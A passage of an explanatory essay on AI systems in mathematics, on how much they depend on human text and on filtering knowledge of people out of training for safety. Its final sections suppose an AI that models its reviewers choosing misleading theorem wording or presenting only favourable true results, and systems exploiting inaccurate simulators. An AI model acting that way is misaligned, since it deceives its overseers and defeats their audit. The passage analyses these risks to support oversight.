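People contributed very different amounts to these results. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that nearly all the October manuscripts came from a simple prompt. Alpöge used his expertise to steer Claude through repeated attempts for about six weeks, but he says it was far ahead of him by the end. His guidance was human input even though it wasn't training data.

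### A sense of which steps are plausible

One explanation is that a model learns from human text which steps are worth trying. As with AlphaProof, an untrained network would have almost no successes to learn from, whereas a language model can write working code from the start.

The comparison between FunSearch and genetic programming is the closest thing to a direct test, and it suggests that learning from human code works better than making random changes from a hand-written list. But genetic programming does not learn from examples, and the comparison did not include a model trained on computer-generated programs, analogous to the synthetic proofs used to train AlphaGeometry's model.

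FunSearch also leaves open what kind of human text matters. Its main model, Codey, came from a general family of language models and was trained further on code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared it with StarCoder, an open model for code, and found that the choice between them made little difference. So for FunSearch's problems, a model may need a lot of human code and very little human prose.

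The 2026 proofs rely on much more specific knowledge. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the second half of the problem to take much longer, because there is no comparable work for a model to draw on. Quanta Magazine reported that Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist in France, wrote that the Riemann proof contains basically all the number theory of the last 50 years.

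These are experts' impressions of finished proofs, and no experiment has tested them by withholding the literature from a model. Witten's remark does imply a prediction, however. If a language model soon solved the second half of the Yang–Mills problem, it would be harder to argue that these models mostly finish what people have half done.

### One model for many problems

A general model also saves the work of building a new system for each problem. Davis writes that DeepMind had conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end because DeepMind could not extend it beyond matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

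Google also uses a rule that AlphaEvolve wrote to assign jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of their computing capacity. Google preferred this rule to deep reinforcement learning partly because it is a few lines of code that engineers can read, debug and predict. This advantage comes from having a system write programs, whatever the system learned from.

Davis objected that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported that AlphaEvolve improved a program for correcting errors in DNA sequencing, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. This self-reported result weakens Davis's objection, although the task still suits AlphaEvolve because a computer can score the results.

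Preparing a problem can take a lot of human work. The mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide the system towards valid solutions. Davis also asked DeepMind to publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve did not beat the record, along with the human time and computing power behind each result.

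The same models work on very different problems, which is strong evidence of their breadth. This doesn't establish that only human text could provide that breadth. No one has built a similarly broad system without human text to compare them with, and the failure to extend AlphaTensor could be due to its game format.

### Where the money went

Companies had already built general language models to sell for other purposes. FunSearch, for example, used one that anyone could access through Google's ordinary service. A team that wanted to start without human text would have to pay for all the training itself.

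Companies have also spent heavily on running these models. According to e15, OpenAI ran about 10,000 cooperating copies of its model on Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that the computing cost about $15 million, Information Age reports. The companies expect a return because models could be used to certify aircraft software or chip designs if a proof checker verifies their answers. AlphaEvolve has reduced the cost of training its own base model, Gemini, by speeding up one calculation enough to cut the total training time by 1%.

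Investment is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, but it is hard to separate from the other two. Companies may have invested in language models because they worked better, but the investment may also be why they work better. Testing this would require giving a similar amount of computing power to a system that starts without human text. None of the published comparisons does this, so the success of language models is weak evidence that the alternatives would have failed.

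### Training against a verifier after pretraining

Human text is often only the first stage of training. AlphaProof then learned mostly from its own proofs, which Lean had checked. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead use their verifiers to choose which programs to keep, and the scores do not change the language model's weights. Novikov and colleagues mention work by Surina and others that combines the two methods by continuing to train the language model during the search, and they think this combination needs more study at AlphaEvolve's scale.

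Reinforcement learning's contribution to the results of 2026 is harder to determine. OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used, but did not name the model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much it learned from text and how much it may have learned by practising against a proof checker. e15 describes verified proofs as synthetic data of the highest quality for training later models, when good human text is running short. If companies use them that way, the share of human text in training could fall even in systems first trained on it.

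### FunSearch's and AlphaEvolve's tally

| Kind of human input | What FunSearch received | What AlphaEvolve received |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | A scoring function for each problem | One or more scoring functions for each problem |
| Hand-built engines and representations | An evolutionary search and a mostly complete program for each problem | An evolutionary search and a starting program, which could be very simple |
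| Chosen problems | A few problems in mathematics and bin packing | More than 50 mathematical problems, many matrix sizes and several engineering tasks |
| Measurements of nature | None | None for mathematics; records of Google's past computing jobs for scheduling |
| Worked solutions | The best-fit rule for bin packing, and any in the model's training code | Google's existing code for engineering tasks, and any in Gemini's training text |
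| General text | The text and code that trained Codey | Gemini's training text, plus optional papers and instructions in the prompt |
| Judgement as feedback | None during the search | None from people during the search; a language model can grade qualities such as simplicity |

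## How far can a system get in mathematics with no human text?

So far, a system that started with no human text has reached elementary textbook theorems. The experiment was tiny compared with AlphaProof's training, so it is weak evidence of what the same approach could do with more computing power. Other researchers have measured how much language pretraining helps a network learn a new idea, or have tried to remove a piece of human knowledge from a language model to see whether the model can rediscover it. Several papers have phrases such as "zero data" or "from scratch" in their titles, but most of their systems started from something that people wrote.

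### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers have nearly exhausted what human data can teach in mathematics, programming and science. They also argue that a system that imitates people won't find what people have missed. They expect future systems to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by acting and observing the results. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

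Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, which found most of its training proofs itself after first learning from human text and human proofs. Its success shows that a system can move from learning from human data to learning from experience, but not whether it could start without human data.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system should learn to pose its own problems as well as solve them. A system that finds its own solutions may still practise only on questions that people wrote. Good questions are expensive to collect, and they might teach very little to a system that is already better than people. Posing problems is harder in mathematics than in Go, because axioms determine what counts as a proof but not which statement to try to prove.

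### MINIMO

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes MINIMO, a system that makes up conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. It starts with a network with random parameters and the axioms of one mathematical domain, which are the statements the domain takes as given. The researchers ran it separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), the arithmetic of natural numbers, and groups. A group is a collection of things that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square.

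Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network, a language model, writes 200 conjectures in a formal language called Peano.
2. A tree search guided by the same network tries to prove each one, expanding up to 1,000 positions.
3. The system extracts training examples from the searches, including the failed ones.
4. The network trains on these examples, which teach it both to prove statements and to write conjectures of a given difficulty.

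An untrained network would normally write gibberish, which makes it hard to imagine AlphaProof starting from random parameters. Poesia and colleagues avoided this problem with a program that allows only symbols that can lead to a well-formed statement. For example, once the network has written one side of an equation between numbers, it can choose only symbols that could form another number. Its conjectures can still be false or pointless. The program also abandons any conjecture longer than 150 tokens, which happens less than 10% of the time. In proof search, Peano lists the valid next steps, so the network only has to rate them.

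MINIMO measures a proof's difficulty by how unlikely the current network was to choose its steps. If the network gave the three steps of a proof probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the whole proof had a probability of 1/64. A three-step proof with each step at 1/2 would have a probability of 1/8, so it would count as easier. MINIMO labels the least likely 10% of proofs in each batch as hard and the most likely 50% as trivial, then prompts the network to generate more hard conjectures. As the network improves, a statement has to be harder to get the same label.

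At first the system proves only about 10% to 20% of its conjectures, which would leave it with little to learn from. Hindsight relabelling gives it more examples. Suppose the network conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but along the way it may prove that 2 + 1 = 3. The system then treats the search as a successful attempt to prove that 2 + 1 = 3, removes the irrelevant steps, and adds the statement to its examples of true conjectures. A single search can supply hundreds of such examples. When Poesia and colleagues switched relabelling off, the system ended up proposing only easy conjectures in all three domains.

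The proofs that MINIMO found for its own conjectures became longer as it trained.

| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, late in training | Longest proof, first and last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 and 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 and 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 and 7 |

Longer proofs of its own conjectures might not help with anything people care about, so the researchers also tested the system on human theorems it had not practised. They used 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's logic textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write proofs in Lean. MINIMO proved more of them after each round of training. Only the final version proved that (*n* + 1) + *m* = (*n* + *m*) + 1 for all natural numbers. Although this looks obvious, proving it from the axioms requires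 induction, which means showing that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. The induction must be on *m*, because starting with *n* gets stuck.

MINIMO trained without human data, which makes it a real counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. AlphaGeometry's synthetic theorems were also made without human data, but they depended on a geometry engine that people had built, whereas MINIMO can work with any axioms written in Peano. Poesia and colleagues mention two earlier provers, TacticZero and rlCoP, that learned by reinforcement learning alone but practised on problems that people had written.

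Its achievements are still very modest. The system never adds a theorem to its library, so it has to prove everything directly from the axioms. Mathematicians prove a useful fact once and then reuse it, and proofs that can't do this may be exponentially longer. Poesia and colleagues chose test theorems that are reasonable to prove without reusing earlier results. If the library grew, Peano's list of legal moves would become very long, and the system would need to learn which earlier results are relevant. Existing methods for this rely on hand-written rules or human proofs.

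MINIMO also ran at a small scale, with five rounds of 200 conjectures, or 1,000 in total, compared with the 80 million statements in AlphaProof's training set. Shah predicted that developers would find general reasoning too hard to build without learning from people. MINIMO's results are consistent with this prediction but are only weak evidence for it, because nobody has tried the method with a growing library and a large budget.

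### What "zero data" and "from scratch" leave in

Absolute Zero works in a similar way, but on computer programs. One language model proposes tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, which runs the code, checks the answers. Each task is about a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. If the program doubles a number, the model might have to:

- predict that an input of 3 gives 6 (deduction);
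- find an input that gives 6 (abduction);
- write a program that turns 1 into 2 and 3 into 6 (induction).

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver gets 2 out of 8 attempts right, the proposer earns 0.75, and if it gets 7 right, the proposer earns 0.125. This favours tasks that the solver can only just manage. The system started with one example program, which returns its input unchanged, and the researchers say it didn't need even that.

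The "zero data" in the paper's title means that people supplied no questions or answers for this stage of training. The models themselves were pretrained Qwen and Llama models, which had already learned from a huge amount of human text. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested them on human coding and mathematics problems, with these average scores out of 100:

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
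| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, before self-play | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, after self-play | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 57,000 human problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without either | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before self-play | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after self-play | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on human problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

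Self-play on coding tasks alone raised the Qwen model's mathematics score by 15.2 points, and the tasks it generated for itself were about as useful as tens of thousands of human ones. But the same training left Llama at 6.8 in mathematics and Qwen at 39.1, although the two models are about the same size. What each model had learned beforehand made far more difference than the self-play. Alibaba's Instruct version of Qwen scored 37.0 without this kind of training, so self-play may mostly have made the model better at using mathematics it had already learned from text.

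*STP* (Self-play Theorem Prover; Dong and Ma, 2025) applied self-play to formal proofs. A conjecturer learns to write statements that the current prover can barely prove, and the prover trains on the proofs it finds. After generating 51.3 billion tokens in training, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems that researchers had translated from ordinary language. The previous best method had proved 13.1%. STP also solved 65.0% of miniF2F and 8 of 644 problems in PutnamBench, with up to 3,200 attempts at each. Later provers, including Mistral AI's Leanstral 1.5, have solved many more PutnamBench problems.

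STP differs from MINIMO more than their shared idea suggests. Its conjecturer and prover both start from pretrained language models, and *Bourbaki* (2025) explains that the prover works on an existing set of theorems as well as the new conjectures. Dong and Ma presented self-play as a way to keep improving when formal proofs are scarce, and did not claim to have removed human data.

Gauthier and Urban (2025) used no pretrained language model in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*. Their 16,197 problems come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work covering more than 350,000 sequences of whole numbers. An earlier system of theirs had found programs that produce many of these sequences. Each problem is to prove that a short program and a fast program always give the same results. For the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, for example, the short program adds up the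 numbers from 1 to *x*, and the fast one calculates (*x*² + *x*)/2.

Z3, an existing prover, can check such a proof if given the statement to prove by induction. In this example, the statement could be that the sum up to *x* equals (*x*² + *x*)/2. It holds for 0, and adding *x* + 1 to the formula for *x* gives the formula for *x* + 1. The system has to generate these statements itself. It first searches short formulas by brute force, gives Z3 a fifth of a second with each candidate, and trains a translation network on the ones that work. The network then produces new candidates, and the cycle repeats.

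The system solved 5,565 of the problems, compared with 2,265 for three standard provers without its suggestions. Human-designed methods for choosing the induction statement solved 5,079 between them, and the learned system solved 1,272 that they missed. "From scratch" is accurate for the solutions, because nobody gave the system an induction statement to imitate. But the problems reflect a great deal of human choice, because they come from sequences that people found worth recording.

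| Kind of human input | MINIMO | Absolute Zero | STP | Gauthier and Urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | A domain's axioms; pose hard but provable statements | Pose and solve tasks of middling difficulty | Pose and prove barely provable statements | Prove that two programs agree |
| Hand-built engines and representations | Peano and a tree search | Python and written prompts | Lean or Isabelle, and filters for conjectures | Z3, a formula language and a brute-force search |
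| Chosen problems | None | None in self-play | An existing set of theorems | 16,197, derived from the encyclopedia |
| Measurements of nature | None | None | None | None |
| Worked solutions | None | Any in the pretraining text | Any in the pretraining text | None |
| General text | None | The pretraining text of Qwen or Llama | The base model's pretraining text | None |
| Judgement as feedback | None | None in self-play | None in self-play | None |

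### Why self-posed problems become long and unimportant

In the last round of its training on groups, the conjecture that took MINIMO the most steps to prove was that for any element *g*, if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then

*e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))).

Here multiplying by *e* changes nothing, like rotating by zero degrees, so both sides equal *e*. A student would see this at once, but the proof takes nine steps because the system has to remove each *e* separately.

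This is a predictable result of rewarding the conjecturer for statements that are provable but hard for the current prover, since the easiest way to make one is to complicate a provable statement. In chess, playing a stronger opponent is already a way to get better at the game, but a long theorem of no particular interest can be hard to prove without making the prover better at much else.

The systems that start from human material have the same difficulty. In STP, Dong and Ma filter out conjectures that look artificially complicated. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) reports that STP's conjectures also tend to cluster in a few topics, even when the starting statements are varied. Onda and colleagues instead show OpenAI's o3 model a file from Mathlib and ask for similar theorems, which keeps the conjectures close to mathematics that people already value. From 40 files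 they got 12,289 conjectures, of which 10,950 were valid Lean and 4,130 were new. Of the new ones, 3,776 were too hard for a standard automatic tactic, though some of these may be false. Even with human theorems as a guide, about two thirds of the statements were invalid or repeated something in Mathlib or an earlier conjecture.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, look for a remedy that doesn't rely on filters for elegance. They build a graph of all theorems, linking two if every prover of a given type would do about equally well on both. A simple conjecturer starts from a theorem the prover can prove and moves at random to one of its neighbours. Chen and Li prove that if every finite set of theorems has many links leading out of it, the number of theorems the system can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds of self-play.

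That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the new theorems could all be sums with larger and larger numbers. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems that lie within a few steps of what the prover can already prove. Two provers might each know six theorems, but if one knows six from the same cluster and the other knows three from each of two clusters, the second has more within reach. To encourage this, they score a set of training theorems by

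Div(*D*) = 1 / Σₓ (*D*ₜ(*x*)² / π(*x*)).

*D* gives the probability of drawing each theorem for training, and *D*ₜ(*x*) is the probability of ending at theorem *x* after drawing one and taking *t* random steps. The weight π(*x*) corrects for some theorems having more links than others. If all the weights are 1 and the walk spreads evenly over ten theorems, the score is 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10. If it always ends at one of two theorems, with equal probability, the score is 2. The score roughly counts the different theorems the training set leads to. The improved conjecturer chooses among a theorem's neighbours to maximize this score, which makes it less likely to produce several versions of the same idea.

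The four contributions that Chen and Li list are all theoretical, and they depend on assumptions that may be hard to satisfy, such as the conjecturer having an efficient way to find a theorem's neighbours. A varied set of theorems could also be unimportant. Mathematicians value a result partly for what it explains or makes possible elsewhere, but the score measures only how far apart the theorems are. Methods that do track importance have so far relied on human judgment, through Mathlib or filters that researchers wrote.

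### How many examples language pretraining saves

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a network could work out the number zero without having trained on it. They trained networks on 10,000 sums using the digits 1 to 9, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, where the symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10 or 20. The test problems used zero as a number, as in 3 − 3 = 0 or 2 + 6 + 0 = 8.

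Some of the networks had first trained on ordinary English from a large collection of web pages. To keep arithmetic out of this text, the researchers turned numbers into words ("100%" became "one hundred percent") and removed any document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45.1% of the documents. The networks had 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

None of the networks solved the problems with zero, whether or not they had trained on English. Two larger open models with a billion parameters also failed, after the researchers replaced the digits with new symbols so that the models could not use what they had already learned about digits. When the researchers left out other digits instead, the networks struggled with 9 and did best with digits in the middle of the range, perhaps because they could estimate a missing digit from its neighbours on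 both sides.

Language pretraining helped once the training data included a few problems with zero. With 64 of these among the 10,000 training problems, the network pretrained on English solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. Networks without language pretraining caught up with more examples. On average, language pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9% across five runs).

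This is one of the cleanest measurements of what human text adds, because the researchers controlled what was in the text. It suggests that text lets a system learn from fewer examples but isn't necessary for learning, at least for this concept. DeepMind found something similar with AlphaGeometry 2, where pretraining on mathematical text gave an early advantage that disappeared with enough synthetic theorems. Halving the number of examples matters a great deal when each one takes an expert a day, but little when a program can generate them with almost no effort.

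The experiment is small, though, and the English text included number words and words like "nothing", so the networks may have learned some idea of zero from them. Research mathematics might depend on text far more than single-digit sums do, or in a different way.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

It is hard to tell whether a language model trained on nearly all published mathematics discovered a result or remembered it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a model forget a known result, then asking it to find the result again. The model would also have to forget everything that leads directly to the result, including rewordings, intermediate lemmas and chains of facts that imply it. A proof checker or hidden test cases would then test the answer.

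In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with 20 well-known algorithms. They used reinforcement learning to train three open language models, one algorithm at a time, to answer questions about the algorithm without revealing any knowledge of it. Another language model judged the answers. They then gave each model a programming task with a time limit that required the forgotten algorithm or something equally fast. The model could run its code and revise it after criticism from a copy of itself, and it had 128 attempts at each level of help.

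The results for one of the models, Google's Gemma-4-12B, show the range. The figures are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes in a network | 88.3 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Euclidean | Finds the largest common divisor of two numbers | 37.5 | 40.6 | 67.2 |
| Moore vote | Finds an item that fills more than half a list | 0.0 | 3.1 | 87.5 |
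| KMP | Finds a word in a long text | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |
| Strassen | Multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, mostly simpler ones. Criticism from another model made them succeed more often but didn't help them recover any new algorithms. Without criticism, they tended to write less with each attempt and sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software.

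Strassen's method is among the nine, although AlphaTensor rediscovered it without any human text. People had already turned AlphaTensor's problem into a game with a score, and its network trained for about a week, while the language models had only a written task and did not learn from one attempt to the next. The result therefore doesn't show that AlphaTensor is better at mathematics. But it does show that a model trained on a large amount of mathematical text may fail to find something that a system with no text can find by searching, if people have set up the search.

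Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat their recovery rates as roughly an upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge probably survived the unlearning. About a quarter of Gemma's answers to test questions still contained something about Dijkstra's algorithm, so its high score there may partly come from memory. Unlearning can also damage a model more widely, which would lower the recovery rates. Gemma's score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82.2 to 45.6 after it unlearned one text-compression algorithm. The researchers point out that the models did much better with step-by-step hints, so they could still write the programs. That doesn't rule out some loss of the ability to think of them.

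A simpler experiment stopped models from writing an algorithm's name, without changing their parameters. This lowered the success rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models, including two with about 30 billion parameters. The models could still solve nearly every task at least once, so the name mainly helped them recall what to write.

A cleaner test would leave an algorithm out of the training text from the start, as Zeng and colleagues did with arithmetic. Zhao, Luo and colleagues considered doing this for their 20 algorithms but decided retraining a model would cost too much.

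## Can a system learn from human text and still lack a model of people?

Systems that started without human text have so far proved only elementary theorems, so a developer might instead train on human text but leave out whatever shows how people think. Researchers have used this kind of filtering to keep knowledge of a subject such as medicine almost entirely out of a language model. No published experiment seems to have tried it with knowledge of human minds, and the existing results suggest that this would be much harder.

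### How developers filter training text

Filtering removes text on a chosen subject before pretraining. More commonly, developers train a model on everything and then train it not to output some of what it learned, but anyone who can retrain the model can usually undo this within a few hundred training steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out text related to biological weapons. To measure what their models knew, they used fairly harmless exam-style questions on topics such as virology. Their method has two stages:

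1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in the training set.
2. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, scores the remaining documents, and the program removes those with high scores.

The main part of pretraining used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did no better than chance when the test scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. They matched an unfiltered model on general knowledge.

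O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with other safeguards. But they did well on questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

Removing whole documents is crude, because an article about farming may contain one sentence about food poisoning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens about medicine. In one version, the medical words stay in the model's input, but training doesn't adjust its parameters to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the words.

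After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent was about 1/30. Models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, which is close to medicine, but not in other subjects.

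Filtering became more effective as the models grew, up to the largest size Rathi and Radford tested. They warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. Radford had seen something similar in 2019, when OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English web pages.

### Why people are harder to remove than medicine

Most documents have nothing to do with medicine, but nearly all ordinary prose contains some information about people. A recipe writer guesses which step a beginner will get wrong, and a court reporter explains why the defendant lied. A blocklist meant to filter out information about human minds would have to include words such as "want", "hope" and "pretend", and would probably remove most of the web.

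A classifier would have a related problem. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies text that contains medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as text that improves a model's medical ability. The difference is probably much larger for knowledge of people. Neighbours arguing over a parking space don't discuss psychology, but a model can learn from their argument how people behave when they feel cheated.

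O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked less well when other researchers tried to remove toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. The findings of psychology experiments are precise facts, so a filter might remove them. Everyday knowledge of what people want and believe comes from almost all documents, so it would probably be harder to filter out.

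A model could also relearn knowledge about people more easily than knowledge of dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues argue that collecting good data would be a major obstacle for anyone trying to restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, since the collection and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, whereas text about people is free. A system that could search the web or exchange messages with users would encounter such text constantly, and the filtered biology models made good use of information in their prompts.

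Filtering might still help with oversight, which in Garrabrant's plan depends on detecting when a system is thinking about people. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier could separate medical from other text almost as well using a filtered model's internal calculations as using an unfiltered model's. The classifier did much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, so the filtered model's calculations probably reflected only that the text was unfamiliar, which may be enough for a warning.

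Developers who mainly want an AI to behave well may prefer adding training text to removing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing discussion of AI from pretraining lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training tokens, lowered it far more. But these documents describe what people want from an AI, so they would give a science-only system some of the knowledge its designers hoped to leave out.

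### Models trained on mathematics and code

If keeping people out of the training data means removing most prose, mainly mathematics and code remain. AlphaProof's network first trained on this mixture, so a model that sees little other text can become a strong prover when it also trains on formal proofs.

For *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) trained models of about 374 million parameters on 132 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 90%. Models trained on more code were better at mathematics and at tasks with a formal output, but worse at some tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. A developer of science-only AI might accept this tradeoff. Petty and colleagues did not test a model trained without prose, and they note that a model trained on almost none might not understand its instructions.

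They also left the programmers' comments in the code. They suspect that training on code next to a description of what it does may be part of the reason code helps with other tasks. If so, removing the comments would remove some of the benefit.

A "code model" can be trained on a lot of prose. *StarCoder* (2023), which introduced the open model that FunSearch's researchers tried, reports that roughly 20% of its training tokens were natural language, including GitHub issues, where users and programmers report and discuss software faults. The model scored 34.2% on a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including the social sciences. Guessing would score 25%, and Meta's LLaMA-13B, a general model of about the same size, scored 46.9%. StarCoder came closer to LLaMA at answering a series of questions about a passage, scoring 0.67 against 0.73, so it had learned to use text about the world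 better than it had learned facts about the world.

No published test seems to measure what a model trained only on mathematics and code knows about people. StarCoder's developers checked their model for social stereotypes using incomplete sentences such as "our housekeeper is BLANK". This measures which descriptions the model associates with groups of people, but not whether it can work out what a person believes.

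Psychologists use stories about false beliefs to test whether children can work out what other people think. In one story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the child has to say where Anna will look. Researchers could give similar stories to a code model and a general model of the same size. For the audit problem, a better test would be to give both models several flawed proofs and ask which proof a human referee is most likely to accept.

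### Traces of people and usable models of them

Almost anything people make contains traces of them. These traces matter for safety when a system can use them to predict what someone will believe, overlook or approve. A chess system can learn to make such predictions without training on any prose.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network from random parameters on the moves of 16 million human chess games. The network received no information about the players, but Karvonen could use its internal calculations to tell strong players from weak ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when he applied the same method to an untrained network. The trained network had apparently learned to estimate a player's skill because this helped it predict the next move.

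Maia-2, another chess network, takes the players' ratings as input and learns to predict the moves that people at each level make, including their mistakes. An opponent could use it to choose a trap that a beginner would probably fall into, so it is a usable model of people, but only of how they play chess.

Maia-2 also shows that a test can underestimate what a system has learned. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions where the network predicts a serious mistake for weak players and the best move for strong ones. At the lowest ratings, it chose the best move only 14.4% of the time. Retraining only its final layer raised this to 82.8%, so the network already contained most of the information needed for the better move. Similarly, a science model that did badly on questions about people might still contain knowledge that a little training could bring out.

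Three kinds of technical text are harder to classify.

A mathematics textbook might warn, "You may want to divide both sides by *x*, but *x* could be zero." The warning describes a mistake that students make as well as a point of algebra. A model trained on thousands of textbooks could learn which steps readers tend to skip, which examples convince them, and that a word like "clearly" discourages them from checking. It would learn nothing about readers' families or finances, but it would know a lot about how they judge mathematical arguments. That knowledge is a usable model of the people who would review the system's proofs.

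A code comment such as "add one to the counter" contains almost no information about people. "Don't change this until the sales team has gone home" contains more, and a long discussion of a software fault may include requests, excuses and attempts to shift blame. A system trained on many such discussions would probably learn a usable model of people at work. Removing all comments and discussions would reduce what it could learn about people, but some programs are designed to influence people, such as code that shows shoppers a countdown to the end of a sale.

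Olympiad organisers choose problems that teenagers can solve in a few hours. A system that trains on these problems can learn that a fairly short solution exists and that most of the given conditions are needed. This helps it guess answers but teaches it little about how a reader will judge a proof. The problems alone therefore contain only traces of people, though even traces can inflate a test score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46% on their biology test. Forum discussions of the same problems, by contrast, show people being persuaded and corrected.

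A developer can remove much of what a system would otherwise learn about people's private lives by training it only on technical text. But that text also contains expert readers' habits of judgement, which matter most for an audit of technical work.

### When a program checks the answer

A verifier can also keep an audit independent, whatever the system knows about people. A system that has learned what reviewers like may get more of its bad designs approved, but a correctly working proof checker would still reject every invalid proof, because its result doesn't depend on how the proof is presented.

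This is why volunteers could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, a general model that almost certainly contains a great deal of information about people. For a result like this, training the system without human text would have added little to the audit.

AlphaProof's translation errors showed that a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Those errors were accidents, but a system with a good model of its reviewers could deliberately choose wording that they would misread. For example, it could prove that no passenger in any "standard timetable" waits more than ten minutes, but define a standard timetable to exclude journeys with a change of train. The conclusion would be misleading even if the proof were valid.

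People can reduce this risk by writing the statement before the system starts work, using definitions that others have already checked. This is easiest for an old conjecture with a settled meaning. It was harder for the Yang–Mills problem, where physicists had to confirm that the Lean code expressed the right question. Reviewers also have to judge any new concepts the system introduces.

A verifier also can't choose which results people should see. A system comparing two transit plans could prove ten true theorems about one plan's advantages and none about its drawbacks. Every theorem would pass, but the selection could still mislead city officials. The verifier doesn't check the explanation that accompanies a proof, or anything else the system does while producing it, so it addresses only part of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation.

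Outside mathematics, the available checks are often weaker. Experiments can be slow. Simulators are faster, but a system that searches for high scores may find designs that succeed only because the simulator is inaccurate. Lacking a model of people would not prevent this, since it requires no knowledge of people.

People have to decide on some results without a mechanical check. Engineers can verify that a signalling system never lets two trains onto the same section of track, but whether a new line will still suit the city in thirty years is a matter of judgement. On questions like that, a system that knows what its reviewers find convincing could mislead them.

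## Is science-only AI without human models still practical?

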